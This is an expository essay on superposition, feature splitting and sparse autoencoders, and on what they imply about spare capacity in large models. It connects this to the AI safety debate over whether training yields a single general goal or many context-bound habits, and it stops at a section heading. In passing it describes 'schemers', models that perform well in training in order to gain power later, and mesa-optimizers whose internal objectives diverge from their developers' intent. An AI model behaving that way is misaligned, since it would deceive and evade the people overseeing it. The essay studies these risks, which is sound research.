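# Superposition and feature splitting as evidence about spare capacity in large models

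## The question and the terms it needs

Superposition and feature splitting are two findings of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks work inside. In superposition, a layer of the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Feature splitting happens when researchers describe the same layer with a larger set of learned components, and a component that covered a broad topic is replaced by several that each cover part of it. Both findings bear on how much spare capacity a large model has, which matters to a dispute in AI safety about the goals a model acquires in training.

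The dispute concerns how a model does well when it trains on many different tasks. It could hold a single general goal and knowledge of how to serve that goal in each task, or it could hold many habits that each operate in only one context. A limit on the length of the model's description favours the general goal, because one goal and one body of knowledge take less space than thousands of separate habits, but a model with spare capacity could keep the habits.

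### The argument from compression

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the compression argument about what they call mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is a model that searches through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training, usually by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments to the network's weights that reduce its error), may produce such a model without anyone intending it. The safety worry is that the model's objective may differ from the one its developers intended, and that the model would keep pursuing it in situations unlike those in training.

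The argument starts from the claim that training tends to favour less complex algorithms. Some tasks need a very complex policy, and a model can save space by encoding how to find that policy instead of the policy itself. Suppose a model is trained on a single long, complicated maze. Listing every turn would take a long description, but a general procedure for solving any maze can be described fairly briefly. If training selects for short descriptions, it might produce a model that can solve all mazes, even though it was trained on only one. The saving depends on structure in the task. Chess positions vary enormously, but one strategy (tree search guided by heuristics) performs well across all of them. Random noise has no such structure, so compression is unlikely to help a classifier that has to learn it.

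Hubinger and colleagues gave a second reason why variety in the tasks should favour search. Let $N$ be the number of task instances, each of which needs a distinct policy, and let $P$ be the total optimization power of training, in bits. The model itself contributes $x$ bits of search whenever it runs, and training must spend $f(x)$ bits to build a searcher of that strength. Training spreads whatever remains over the $N$ instances, so that each instance receives

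$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. If each further bit of search takes more training effort to build than the last, the best $x$ lies where $f'(x) = N$, so doubling the number of instances doubles the effort worth putting into one more bit. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The formula limits training effort rather than storage, so a model with unlimited storage would face the same shortage. Evidence of spare capacity can therefore count against the maze argument without counting against this one.

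In their account, model size sets a hard limit on the complexity of the functions a network can represent. Training that selects for performance therefore favours compact policies, which make the most of a given size. They also note that developers may penalize complexity explicitly, and that networks tend to fit simple functions to data even without a penalty. Those two pressures towards compactness could persist in a model with plenty of room. Greater size also widens the range of algorithms that training can reach, including mesa-optimizers, so a model with more room may be under less pressure to adopt a general search but more capable of adopting one.

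A model can use search without having a single goal. It could search for exits in mazes and for something quite different when it writes code. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but granted in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them. The compression argument for one general objective, rather than many local ones, needs the further premise that a single goal takes noticeably less capacity to store than several.

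### What a simpler goal saves

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gave rough estimates of how much it takes to store a goal in a network. He was asking whether training would select "schemers", models that perform well in training as a way to gain power later, because a schemer's goal can be simpler than the goals of other well-performing models. His estimates are also relevant to spare capacity because they are expressed in parameters, the adjustable weights of a network.

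Carlsmith separated two meanings of simplicity. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is, roughly, the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He preferred the second because parameters are a resource that training actually has to work with, and an algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other purposes.

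Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, and at most 1 per cent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty. If it has at least 10,000 such concepts, each uses at most about a million parameters, so a goal that avoided the concept of honesty would save at most a millionth of the model. Carlsmith thought the true saving was far smaller, because a capable model needs the concept anyway to understand the world and its task, and a goal only has to point to it. Singling out one of $2^{50}$ concepts takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. He offered this as an aid to intuition and expected the details to be tricky.

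Extending the estimate to a competition between one goal and many habits takes some care, because a habit, unlike a pointer, needs weights that recognise its context and weights that produce the response. If each habit took a million parameters, ten thousand habits would occupy 1 per cent of the trillion-parameter model, and a million would fill it. A million context-bound goals at 50 parameters each would occupy 0.005 per cent. The argument that large models have capacity to spare is therefore strong for goals that reuse concepts the model already has, but much weaker for habits that each require their own computation.

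The reply also depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith found most compelling is that simpler functions free up parameters, in which case a tiny saving should have a tiny effect. He also mentioned that gradient descent might favour simple functions whether or not parameters are scarce. If that bias is strong enough, even a small difference in simplicity could decide the outcome, and measurements of spare capacity would not reveal that bias.

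### Motivations tied to context

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory derives the habits directly from how learning works. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, summarises the version about people. In this version, human values are influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement events and activated by particular contexts. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as "tell a joke". This forms a "shard" of friendship that affects later choices.

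*Shard theory*, a topic page on the online forum LessWrong, applies the same definition to artificial networks, where shards are computations that activate in particular contexts and steer behaviour. When a shard leads to reinforcement, its circuits grow stronger and it becomes more likely to trigger on similar inputs. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires" in an interview with Pope.

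In shard theory, reinforcement strengthens the computation that was active at the time. No step compares the whole collection of shards with the shorter description that a single goal would allow. This is not a claim about storage, and capacity matters only because the model needs enough room for all the shards. A shard can be a fixed reflex, but it can also pursue an outcome when something in the situation activates it, so "many habits" here covers everything from stock responses to small local goals.

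### Features, width and superposition

Asking whether a model has room for its habits requires a unit to count. When a network processes a word or an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector, and the length of that list is the layer's width, $m$. In layers whose design gives individual entries a special role, each entry is the output of one neuron. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the distance along that direction as the feature's strength.

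Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through a case with three features in a layer of width 2. Let the features be "the text is in French", "the text mentions a dog" and "the text contains computer code". Three directions in a plane cannot all stand at right angles to one another, and an even spacing puts them 120 degrees apart:

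$$w_{\text{French}} = (1,\, 0), \quad w_{\text{dog}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_{\text{code}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

A French text with no dogs and no code gives the activation vector $(1, 0)$. The reading for a feature is the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which is 1 for French and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for both dogs and code. These two false readings are interference, the error caused by other active features with overlapping directions. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them, so the layer has stored three features in two dimensions without loss.

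The arrangement works less well when features occur together. A French text about a dog gives the sum of two directions, and the readings are $\tfrac{1}{2}$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-1$. After the ReLU, both true features appear at half strength. If all three features are present in equal measure, their directions cancel, and the result is identical to that of a text with none of them. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

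The neurons in this layer are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The first neuron, for example, takes the value 1 for French and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for both dogs and code. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered superposition as an explanation for the many polysemantic neurons in real networks, and suggested that a network in superposition behaves like a noisy copy of a larger and sparser one. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features whose directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but the value read for one feature is unaffected by the other. The number of polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of crowding.

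The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but admitted that it is slightly circular. Using it to study spare capacity is awkward because it requires assuming that features stop sharing neurons once a model is big enough.

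### The sparse autoencoder and three numbers

The directions are known from the start in the example with French, dogs and code, but in a trained language model researchers have to estimate them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. This approach is called dictionary learning. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and their version is convenient to write down.

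An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes $F$ numbers, one for each unit:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right).$$

The decoder gives each unit a direction $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$ and adds the directions up in proportion to those numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}.$$

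Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{W}$ and the offsets $b$ to lower a loss with two parts, averaged over many activation vectors:

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean of } (R + \lambda S), \qquad R = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The first part, $R$, is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation vector and the rebuilt one. The second, $S$, is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the units and so pushes most of them to zero on any one input. The researcher picks its weight, $\lambda$. Without the factor $\ell_i$, the length of the unit's direction $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every direction to match.

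A latent is one unit of an SAE's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues call these units "features", but it is better to keep the two words apart because a latent is an estimate of a feature. It may match one feature, cover part of one, blend several, or correspond to nothing the model uses. No term in the SAE's loss measures whether the model's later layers use a latent's direction.

Three numbers are easy to confuse. The width $m$ is part of the model's design. The number of features in a layer depends on what the model has learned and on how a feature is defined, and nobody knows it for a large model. The dictionary size $F$ is the number of latents, which the researcher chooses. Templeton and colleagues fitted three dictionaries to the same middle layer of the same model, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest, but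 the model's width and features were the same for all three. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, so outsiders cannot compare these dictionary sizes with its width.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a model as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. Dictionary size has no fixed place in this order, so a dictionary of 34 million latents is not evidence that the model has 34 million features. Similarly, narrower latents in a larger dictionary do not by themselves show that the model has narrower features.

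### Room in activations and room in parameters

Spare capacity is room to represent or compute more without raising the error on what the model already does. A model can have that room in its activations or its parameters, and can run out of one before the other. A layer's width limits the room in its activations, and when the layer is too narrow, features interfere with each other, as when French and dogs each came out at half strength. The number of parameters limits how many separate computations the network can carry out to detect features and act on them. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call "capacity", and treat storing features and computing new ones as separate problems with separate limits.

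A habit takes up room in both a network's width and its parameters, but a rare habit mainly takes up parameters. On an input where the habit is inactive, it adds nothing to the activation vector and causes no interference, but its weights remain in the network. Width and parameters also grow at different rates. A square weight matrix between two layers of width $m$ holds $m^2$ weights, so doubling the width doubles the number of dimensions and quadruples the number of weights.

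The compression argument concerns the length of the model's description, which is closest to a count of parameters, but research on superposition mostly measures activations. We therefore can't infer from how crowded a layer is whether the network has parameters to spare for many more habits.

### What each view predicts

I inferred the table's predictions about features from the positions of Hubinger and colleagues, Carlsmith, and Pope and Turner, who did not make such predictions themselves. Compression appears in two rows because pressure from limited capacity should ease as models grow, while a built-in preference for simple functions may not weaken.

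Narrow features and shared content do not sharply distinguish the views. A model with one general goal still needs narrow knowledge of each task, so narrow features alone are not evidence against such a goal. And on Carlsmith's picture of pointers, a model could have a single representation of honesty, shared across languages and tasks, and a hundred context-bound goals that all point to it. Goal-relevant representations are more telling evidence. These are representations that, when altered, change which outcomes the model acts toward, not just what it knows or how it writes.

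| View | Crowding as models grow | Narrow features | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression from scarce room | Has to stay high for the pressure to last | Few beyond what task knowledge requires | One goal across tasks, with weaker pressure to share if room opens up |
| Compression from a built-in simplicity bias | May ease without consequence | Few beyond task knowledge, even with room to spare | One goal across tasks at every size |
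| Reply from large capacity | Eases, or costs little | More of them, alongside general ones | Common content is possible, and separate goals and habits can survive |
| Shard theory | No direct prediction | Many, including some that steer behaviour only in their own context | Common content is possible, and motivations differ by context |

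## How many features a layer can store and compute

The features for French, dogs and code fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one was present at a time. Whether a layer with thousands of dimensions has room for more features depends on how many can share a given width, how much error the sharing adds, and whether the network can compute with features stored this way. Most of the answers come from small trained networks and from proofs, where the researcher knows the features in advance.

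### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built the standard toy model to find out when training produces overlapping features. The input is a list of $d$ numbers, each standing for one feature. Each feature is active with probability $p$, in which case it takes a random value between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. A matrix $W$ maps the list to a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and the same matrix turned on its side maps it back:

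$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The $i$-th column of $W$, written $w_i$, is the direction that stores feature $i$, and the network reads the feature along that same direction. Training adjusts $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_{i} I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

The researcher chooses the importance $I_i$, which represents how much an error on feature $i$ would matter to a real network's task.

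This network is trained only to reconstruct the features after they pass through the bottleneck. It can drop a feature (by setting $w_i$ to zero), give it a dimension of its own, or store it in a direction that overlaps with others. Elhage and colleagues trained it on 20 features in 5 dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network kept only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it kept more of them in overlapping directions, starting with overlap among the less important ones. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five however rare the features were.

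The network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When all five were always active, it kept two, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

### Why sparsity makes overlap cheap

Without the ReLU, the loss is a contest between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes, which is the sum of $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ over all pairs of different features. Interference always wins once the features outnumber the dimensions, so a purely linear network never gains from overlap. To see what the ReLU changes, sort the inputs by how many features are active. The average loss is then

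$$L = (1-p)^d L_0 + p(1-p)^{d-1} L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{d-2} L_2 + \dots + p^d L_d,$$

where $L_k$ collects the loss on inputs with exactly $k$ active features. When $p$ is small, the first two terms dominate. On an input with one active feature, the ReLU removes negative interference, as it did for French. A negative offset can also remove small positive interference, at the price of weakening the true readings a little. What remains is mostly the error on inputs where several features occur together, and those inputs are rare.

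Shi and colleagues quantify this with two features and a single dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If the layer stores the first and drops the second, the expected squared error is $p$. If it stores them in opposite directions, the activation is $f_1 - f_2$, and one ReLU reads the positive part while another reads the negative part. Both readings are correct unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and both readings are zero. This happens with probability $p^2$ and gives a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the total expected error is $2p^2$. For features that each occur in 1% of inputs, the expected error is 0.01 if the layer drops one and 0.0002 if they share the dimension.

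The result depends on the ReLU. The best linear readout of the same activation recovers only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. A researcher who tested this layer with a linear probe could conclude that it represented both features badly, even though the network could recover them almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on two features with only one dimension to represent them, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times the first's and the activation probability from 1 to 0.01. Depending on these settings, the networks represented only the first feature, both features, or only the second, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt. Formulas for the loss of each arrangement predicted similar boundaries, because the best arrangement changes where two of the loss curves cross. A small change in how often a feature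 occurs can therefore determine whether the network represents it.

How often features occur together also matters. Two features that almost never occur together can take opposite directions with almost no interference, while two that often do may need separate directions. This favours storing narrow habits. A feature that triggers a habit in tax returns and one that triggers a different habit in love poems would rarely be active on the same text, so the two could share a direction with little interference. In the toy model, however, such features may not be worth storing, because dropping a feature that is both rare and unimportant adds little to the loss.

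### Capacity as a share of a dimension

Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, measured how much of a layer each feature takes up. They defined the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum runs over all the features, including $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and the figure falls as other directions overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues had the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality".

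Take the three directions for French, dogs and code. Each has length 1, and two directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of $-\tfrac12$, so

$$C_{\text{French}} = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14} = \frac23 .$$

The other two features have the same capacity by symmetry, and the three capacities add up to 2, the width of the layer. In general, the sum cannot exceed $m$. One way to prove this is to write $A = WW^{\top}$, so that the denominator of $C_i$ becomes $w_i^{\top} A\, w_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $C_i \le w_i^{\top} A^{+} w_i$, where $A^{+}$ is the inverse of $A$ on the space that the features span. The right-hand sides add up to the dimension of that space, which is at most $m$.

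In a toy network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the features' capacities clustered at a few fractions. Each feature has capacity $\tfrac12$ in a pair of opposite directions, $\tfrac23$ in a triangle, $\tfrac34$ in a tetrahedron and $\tfrac25$ in a pentagon. They suspected that this neat geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model. They also found that doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned, as long as there were far more features than dimensions.

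Spare capacity here depends on how much error another feature would add, which the sum of capacities does not measure. In a plane, the sum is already 2 with two features at right angles, and it is still 2 with three features in a triangle. If the layer has to store a fourth feature, "the text rhymes", four directions spaced 90 degrees apart have capacity $\tfrac12$ each, which again makes 2. An input with one active feature still gives a perfect reading after the ReLU. With two active features, the triangle returns both at half strength, a squared error of $\tfrac12$. The four-feature arrangement reads four of the six possible pairs perfectly and loses the other two altogether, for an average squared error of $\tfrac23$. The fourth feature therefore adds very little error if features seldom occur together, even though the layer had no unused capacity by the sum.

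Scherlis and colleagues also used a variant of the toy model with a quadratic loss to work out when sharing dimensions reduces the loss. The answer depends on the ratio $\mathbb{E}[f^4]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2$, which is large for a feature that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. Features of middling importance can get a fraction of a dimension if the ratio is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, but below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or none. If a feature is nonzero with probability $p$, and is then equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, the ratio is $1/p$, so such features can share dimensions when they are active on less than a third of inputs.

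For larger layers, there is a limit on how far apart the directions can be on average. Shi and colleagues give the minimum total overlap for $d$ directions of length 1, from which the average squared overlap between two features is at least

$$\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)} .$$

In a layer of width $m = 1{,}000$, the best arrangement of 2,000 features has an average squared overlap of about 0.0005. With 500 times as many features, a million, the average only roughly doubles, to just under 0.001, and it never rises above $1/m$. The interference on a typical input depends much more on how many features are active together. If ten are active at full strength and their effects are as likely to cancel as to add, the false reading on some other feature is typically about $\sqrt{10/1000}$, or 0.1.

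### Reading every feature with one linear map

Even when the typical error is 0.1, some combinations of features may produce a far larger one. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, looked for guarantees that hold for every combination. They focused on linear readings because each layer of a network first takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. In their setting, at most $k$ of the $d$ features are active, each feature has a value between $-1$ and 1, and one fixed linear map must read every feature's value to within an error $\epsilon$.

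They proved that, for a fixed $\epsilon$, a width of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough. The proof fills $W$ with random entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can't shift any reading by more than $\epsilon$ between them. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than that is at most $2e^{-m\epsilon^2/2k^2}$. There are fewer than $d^2/2$ pairs, so a suitable arrangement must exist once

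$$m \ge 4\left(\frac{k}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln d .$$

With ten active features and an allowed error of one half, this formula gives a width of about 22,000 for a million features. A width of 44,000 is enough for a trillion, so the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. The required width grows much faster with the number of active features than with the number stored. With 100 active features, storing a million features takes 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than giving each feature its own dimension would take.

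Some of that extra width comes from this particular construction, but most of it is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues showed that any linear map with the same guarantee needs a width of at least order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$, provided that $\epsilon$ is larger than $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{d}$. Adding an offset and an activation function such as the ReLU does not reduce the required width much. A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activations needs a width of only order $k \log(d/k)$, but a layer cannot do that search in one linear step. The upper bound shows that good arrangements exist, but does not guarantee that training finds one.

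Garg and colleagues also separated the direction used to store a feature from the direction used to read it. If the directions that store "cat" and "happy" are only 45 degrees apart, a probe for "cat" can still be exact if it is at right angles to the direction that stores "happy". They constructed cases in which all the storage directions were nearly parallel and every feature was still readable. Such cases do not arise when both kinds of direction have length close to 1. In a trained model, though, overlap between storage directions is at best an indirect measure of interference, because the harm depends on how later layers read the features.

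### Computing new features

"French" and "dog" can both be readable from a layer that has not computed "a French text about a dog". Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values with shared neurons, so some computation in superposition is possible. How much is possible matters for habits, because the model has to detect the context in which each habit applies.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit that is far tighter than the limit on storage. Their main task starts with $d$ features that are each true or false, and a list of $d'$ pairs. For each pair, the network has to output whether both features are true. The architecture is fixed and has to work for any list, so the weights must record which list it is. That makes the lower bound a matter of counting. There are about 500 billion pairs among a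 million features, so naming one pair takes about 39 bits, and no clever arrangement of directions can avoid this. A full list takes on the order of $d' \log d'$ bits. Since a square weight matrix has $m^2$ entries, a network of fixed depth, with a fixed number of bits per weight, can compute at most on the order of

$$d' \sim \frac{m^2}{\log m}$$

outputs. A width that can store exponentially many features can compute only about as many as it has weights, less a logarithmic factor.

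The limit assumes that the inputs have two active features and that the outputs come in a specified order. Without that order, the known limits are looser. The limit still applies if the network makes mistakes on less than a fixed fraction (below one half) of the inputs that the proof considers. More layers or more precise weights raise the limit.

The most important condition for this result is that the network must be able to realise any list in the family. A single function can need a much smaller network. Shi and colleagues compare the result with a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes all of the roughly $d^2/2$ pairs of $d$ features readable at once, with a width that grows only like $\sqrt{d}$, apart from logarithmic factors and the error tolerance. The two results are compatible because "every pair" is one short instruction, so the network has no list to store. Both results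 describe growth and don't estimate the size of real networks, because the logarithmic factors can be enormous. In a simpler version of the construction, the width grows as $\log^8 d$, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

The maze argument for compression depends on the same distinction between a rule and a list. Unrelated habits are like a list, and each one takes additional bits to store, no matter how much the features overlap.

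Adler and Shavit showed that networks can come close to their limit. For any list of $d'$ feature pairs, their construction computes whether both features in each pair are active, using a width of order $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$ and a constant number of layers. In the simplest case, each pair's output gets a small random set of neurons. For "a French text about a dog", "French" and "dog" each add 1 to every neuron in the set, and each neuron has an offset of $-1$, so the neurons give 1 if both features are active and 0 if only one is. Neurons that belong to several sets produce some stray activity, but averaging over the set weakens it enough for a later threshold to remove it. Features that appear in many pairs need a different scheme. The construction assumes at most two active inputs, and allowing $k$ of them multiplies the required network size by a factor that grows like $k2^k$, with a further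 logarithmic term. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found that small networks trained by gradient descent on this sort of task route features to neurons in the same way.

The bit count gives a rough ceiling for the trillion-parameter model in Carlsmith's estimates. At 8 bits per parameter and 39 bits per pair, the weights could specify about 200 billion arbitrary conjunctions if they did nothing else. If each habit took a thousand conjunctions, there would be room for 200 million habits, 200 times as many as would fit at a million parameters each. The calculation doesn't show that training could pack habits this tightly, and the result depends heavily on how much capacity a single habit uses, which nobody has measured.

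*Compressed Computation* (2025) instead concludes from the gap between storage and computation that models are likely to face strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible. That follows if a model has more useful things to compute than its weights can specify. The theorem gives an upper limit but doesn't establish how close a trained model comes to it.

Training may also leave some of a network's capacity for computation unused. Shi and colleagues review three studies of a network with 50 neurons that has to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. In the first, Braun and colleagues reported a lower loss than a network could achieve by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, and took this as a sign of shared computation. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to an accidental linear mixing of the features in the task, and found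 that it disappeared when they removed the mixing. In the third study, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. When they replaced the square with a fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100 features imperfectly, using five to seven neurons for each. The width and features were the same in both cases, so the squared-error network's failure to handle 50 features was not evidence that it had too few neurons to compute them.

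### Mixed neurons with room to spare

Neurons can be polysemantic even when features aren't crowded, as in the layer whose feature directions lay at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) found another cause, which they called incidental polysemanticity, in networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The mixing of features in one neuron starts with the network's random initial weights. By chance, two features may both begin slightly aligned with the same neuron. Training then strengthens this alignment, and noise in the activations or a penalty that favours sparse activity can preserve it. By the end of training, the neuron responds to both features, while other neurons may be unused.

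Collisions of this kind are common even in a wide layer. If 1,000 features each settled on one of 10,000 neurons at random, about 50 pairs would share a neuron, even though 1,000 neurons would be enough to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained networks, but it is unknown how many of the polysemantic neurons in large language models arise this way.

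### Whether a crowded layer is full

Superposition is stronger evidence of crowding than polysemantic neurons are, because it shows that the layer has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. It is harder to tell whether such a layer also leaves some features out.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, examined this in the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow layers, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width grew, more features gained substantial length, until at a critical width the network represented all of them. The critical width was roughly proportional to $k \ln(d/k)$, where $k$ is now the average number of active features. That expression is about 265 for these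 settings, and the constant of proportionality is neither very large nor very small, so a layer far narrower than 10,000 dimensions can represent all 10,000 features.

The network represented more features than it had dimensions both below and above the critical width. Below it, the network could not fit every feature, and extra width went to features it had been dropping. Above it, every feature was already represented, and extra width could only reduce the interference among them. The number of features per dimension was highest near the critical width, where the network was just able to represent every feature, so a very crowded layer may not be missing any.

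Guo and colleagues also made some features more likely to be active than others. Networks below the critical width then tended to represent the common features and drop the rare ones, and representing all the features took more width. If large models behave this way, the triggers of rare habits would be among the last features to get a direction, so ending a shortage of width would mainly benefit those habits.

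In the toy model, Guo and colleagues had the full list of features, so they could see which were missing and tell whether the layer was dropping useful features or had room for more. No such list exists for a language model. Its overlapping directions show that it represents more features than it has dimensions, but this could be true of a layer that drops thousands of useful features or one that could easily store thousands more.

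Counting the features that a probe can read from a layer may not help either, because the model may not use some of them. Shi and colleagues report a result by Hänni and colleagues that a random, untrained layer makes every pairwise conjunction of its inputs approximately readable, given enough neurons.

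## How feature crowding changes as models grow

The rate at which error falls as models get wider is a clue to whether their layers leave features out. Error falls at one rate when the added width stores missing features and at another when it reduces interference among features already stored. Researchers can measure a large model's error without a list of its features.

### Two ways for width to lower the loss

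Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, worked out the two rates in a version of the toy model where some features are more common than others. They ranked the features from most to least common and, in most runs, made the feature at rank $i$ active with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so frequency falls faster with rank when $\alpha$ is larger. The number of features $d$ was 1,000 in the smaller networks and 10,240 in the larger ones. Within each group, $d$ stayed the same as the width $m$ changed.

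Liu and colleagues controlled how many features the network stored through weight decay, a standard adjustment that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. With ordinary weight decay, the directions of rarer features shrank to almost nothing, and the network stored about as many features as it had dimensions. The researchers call this weak superposition. To get strong superposition, they changed weight decay so that it pulled every direction towards length 1. The network then stored all the features, in overlapping directions.

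Suppose a network in weak superposition stores the $m$ most common features perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored feature adds its squared strength to the loss whenever it is active. Strengths in this model are random values between 0 and 2, whose average square is $\tfrac43$, so

$$L = \frac43 \sum_{i=m+1}^{d} p_i .$$

Apart from the constant, the loss is the total frequency of the features left out. When $\alpha$ is above 1 and $d$ is much larger than $m$, this total falls roughly as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. The trained networks' losses were close to this prediction. The loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

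In strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes mainly from interference, which grows with the squared overlaps between feature directions. When many directions are spread evenly in $m$ dimensions, their squared overlaps average about $1/m$, so the loss should fall as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency patterns. Liu and colleagues tested exponential, power-law and linear declines in feature frequency and found exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, respectively.

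The table applies both rules to $\alpha = 1.5$, with an unlimited supply of ever rarer features.

| Width | Feature occurrences left out, weak superposition | Loss relative to width 1,000, weak | Loss relative to width 1,000, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1.7% | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 1.2% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Doubling the width cuts the loss to 0.71 of its former value in weak superposition and to 0.5 in strong superposition. In the weak case, the network gains the features at ranks 1,001 to 2,000, the last of which is about a third as common as the feature at rank 1,000. In the strong case, the network already represented all of these features, and the added width reduces the interference between them.

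The figure of 0.71 assumes a practically endless list of features. If there were only 10,240, the same doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would cut the loss to 0.57 of its previous value, because fewer features would be left out. A fast decline in the loss therefore does not by itself establish strong superposition.

Rare features complicate the strong case too. Only about $m^2/2$ directions can keep their overlaps uniformly small, which is 500,000 at width 1,000 and two million at width 2,000. In the toy networks, the most common features were arranged this way, while the rarer ones had larger overlaps that sometimes barely shrank as the width grew. If the rare features dominate the loss, it should fall as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. Liu and colleagues measured exponents close to the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$, which are equal at $\alpha = 1.5$. Extra width can thus make a rare feature readable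 when it already had a direction but also had heavy interference. For a habit with a rare trigger, this could matter as much as gaining a direction.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

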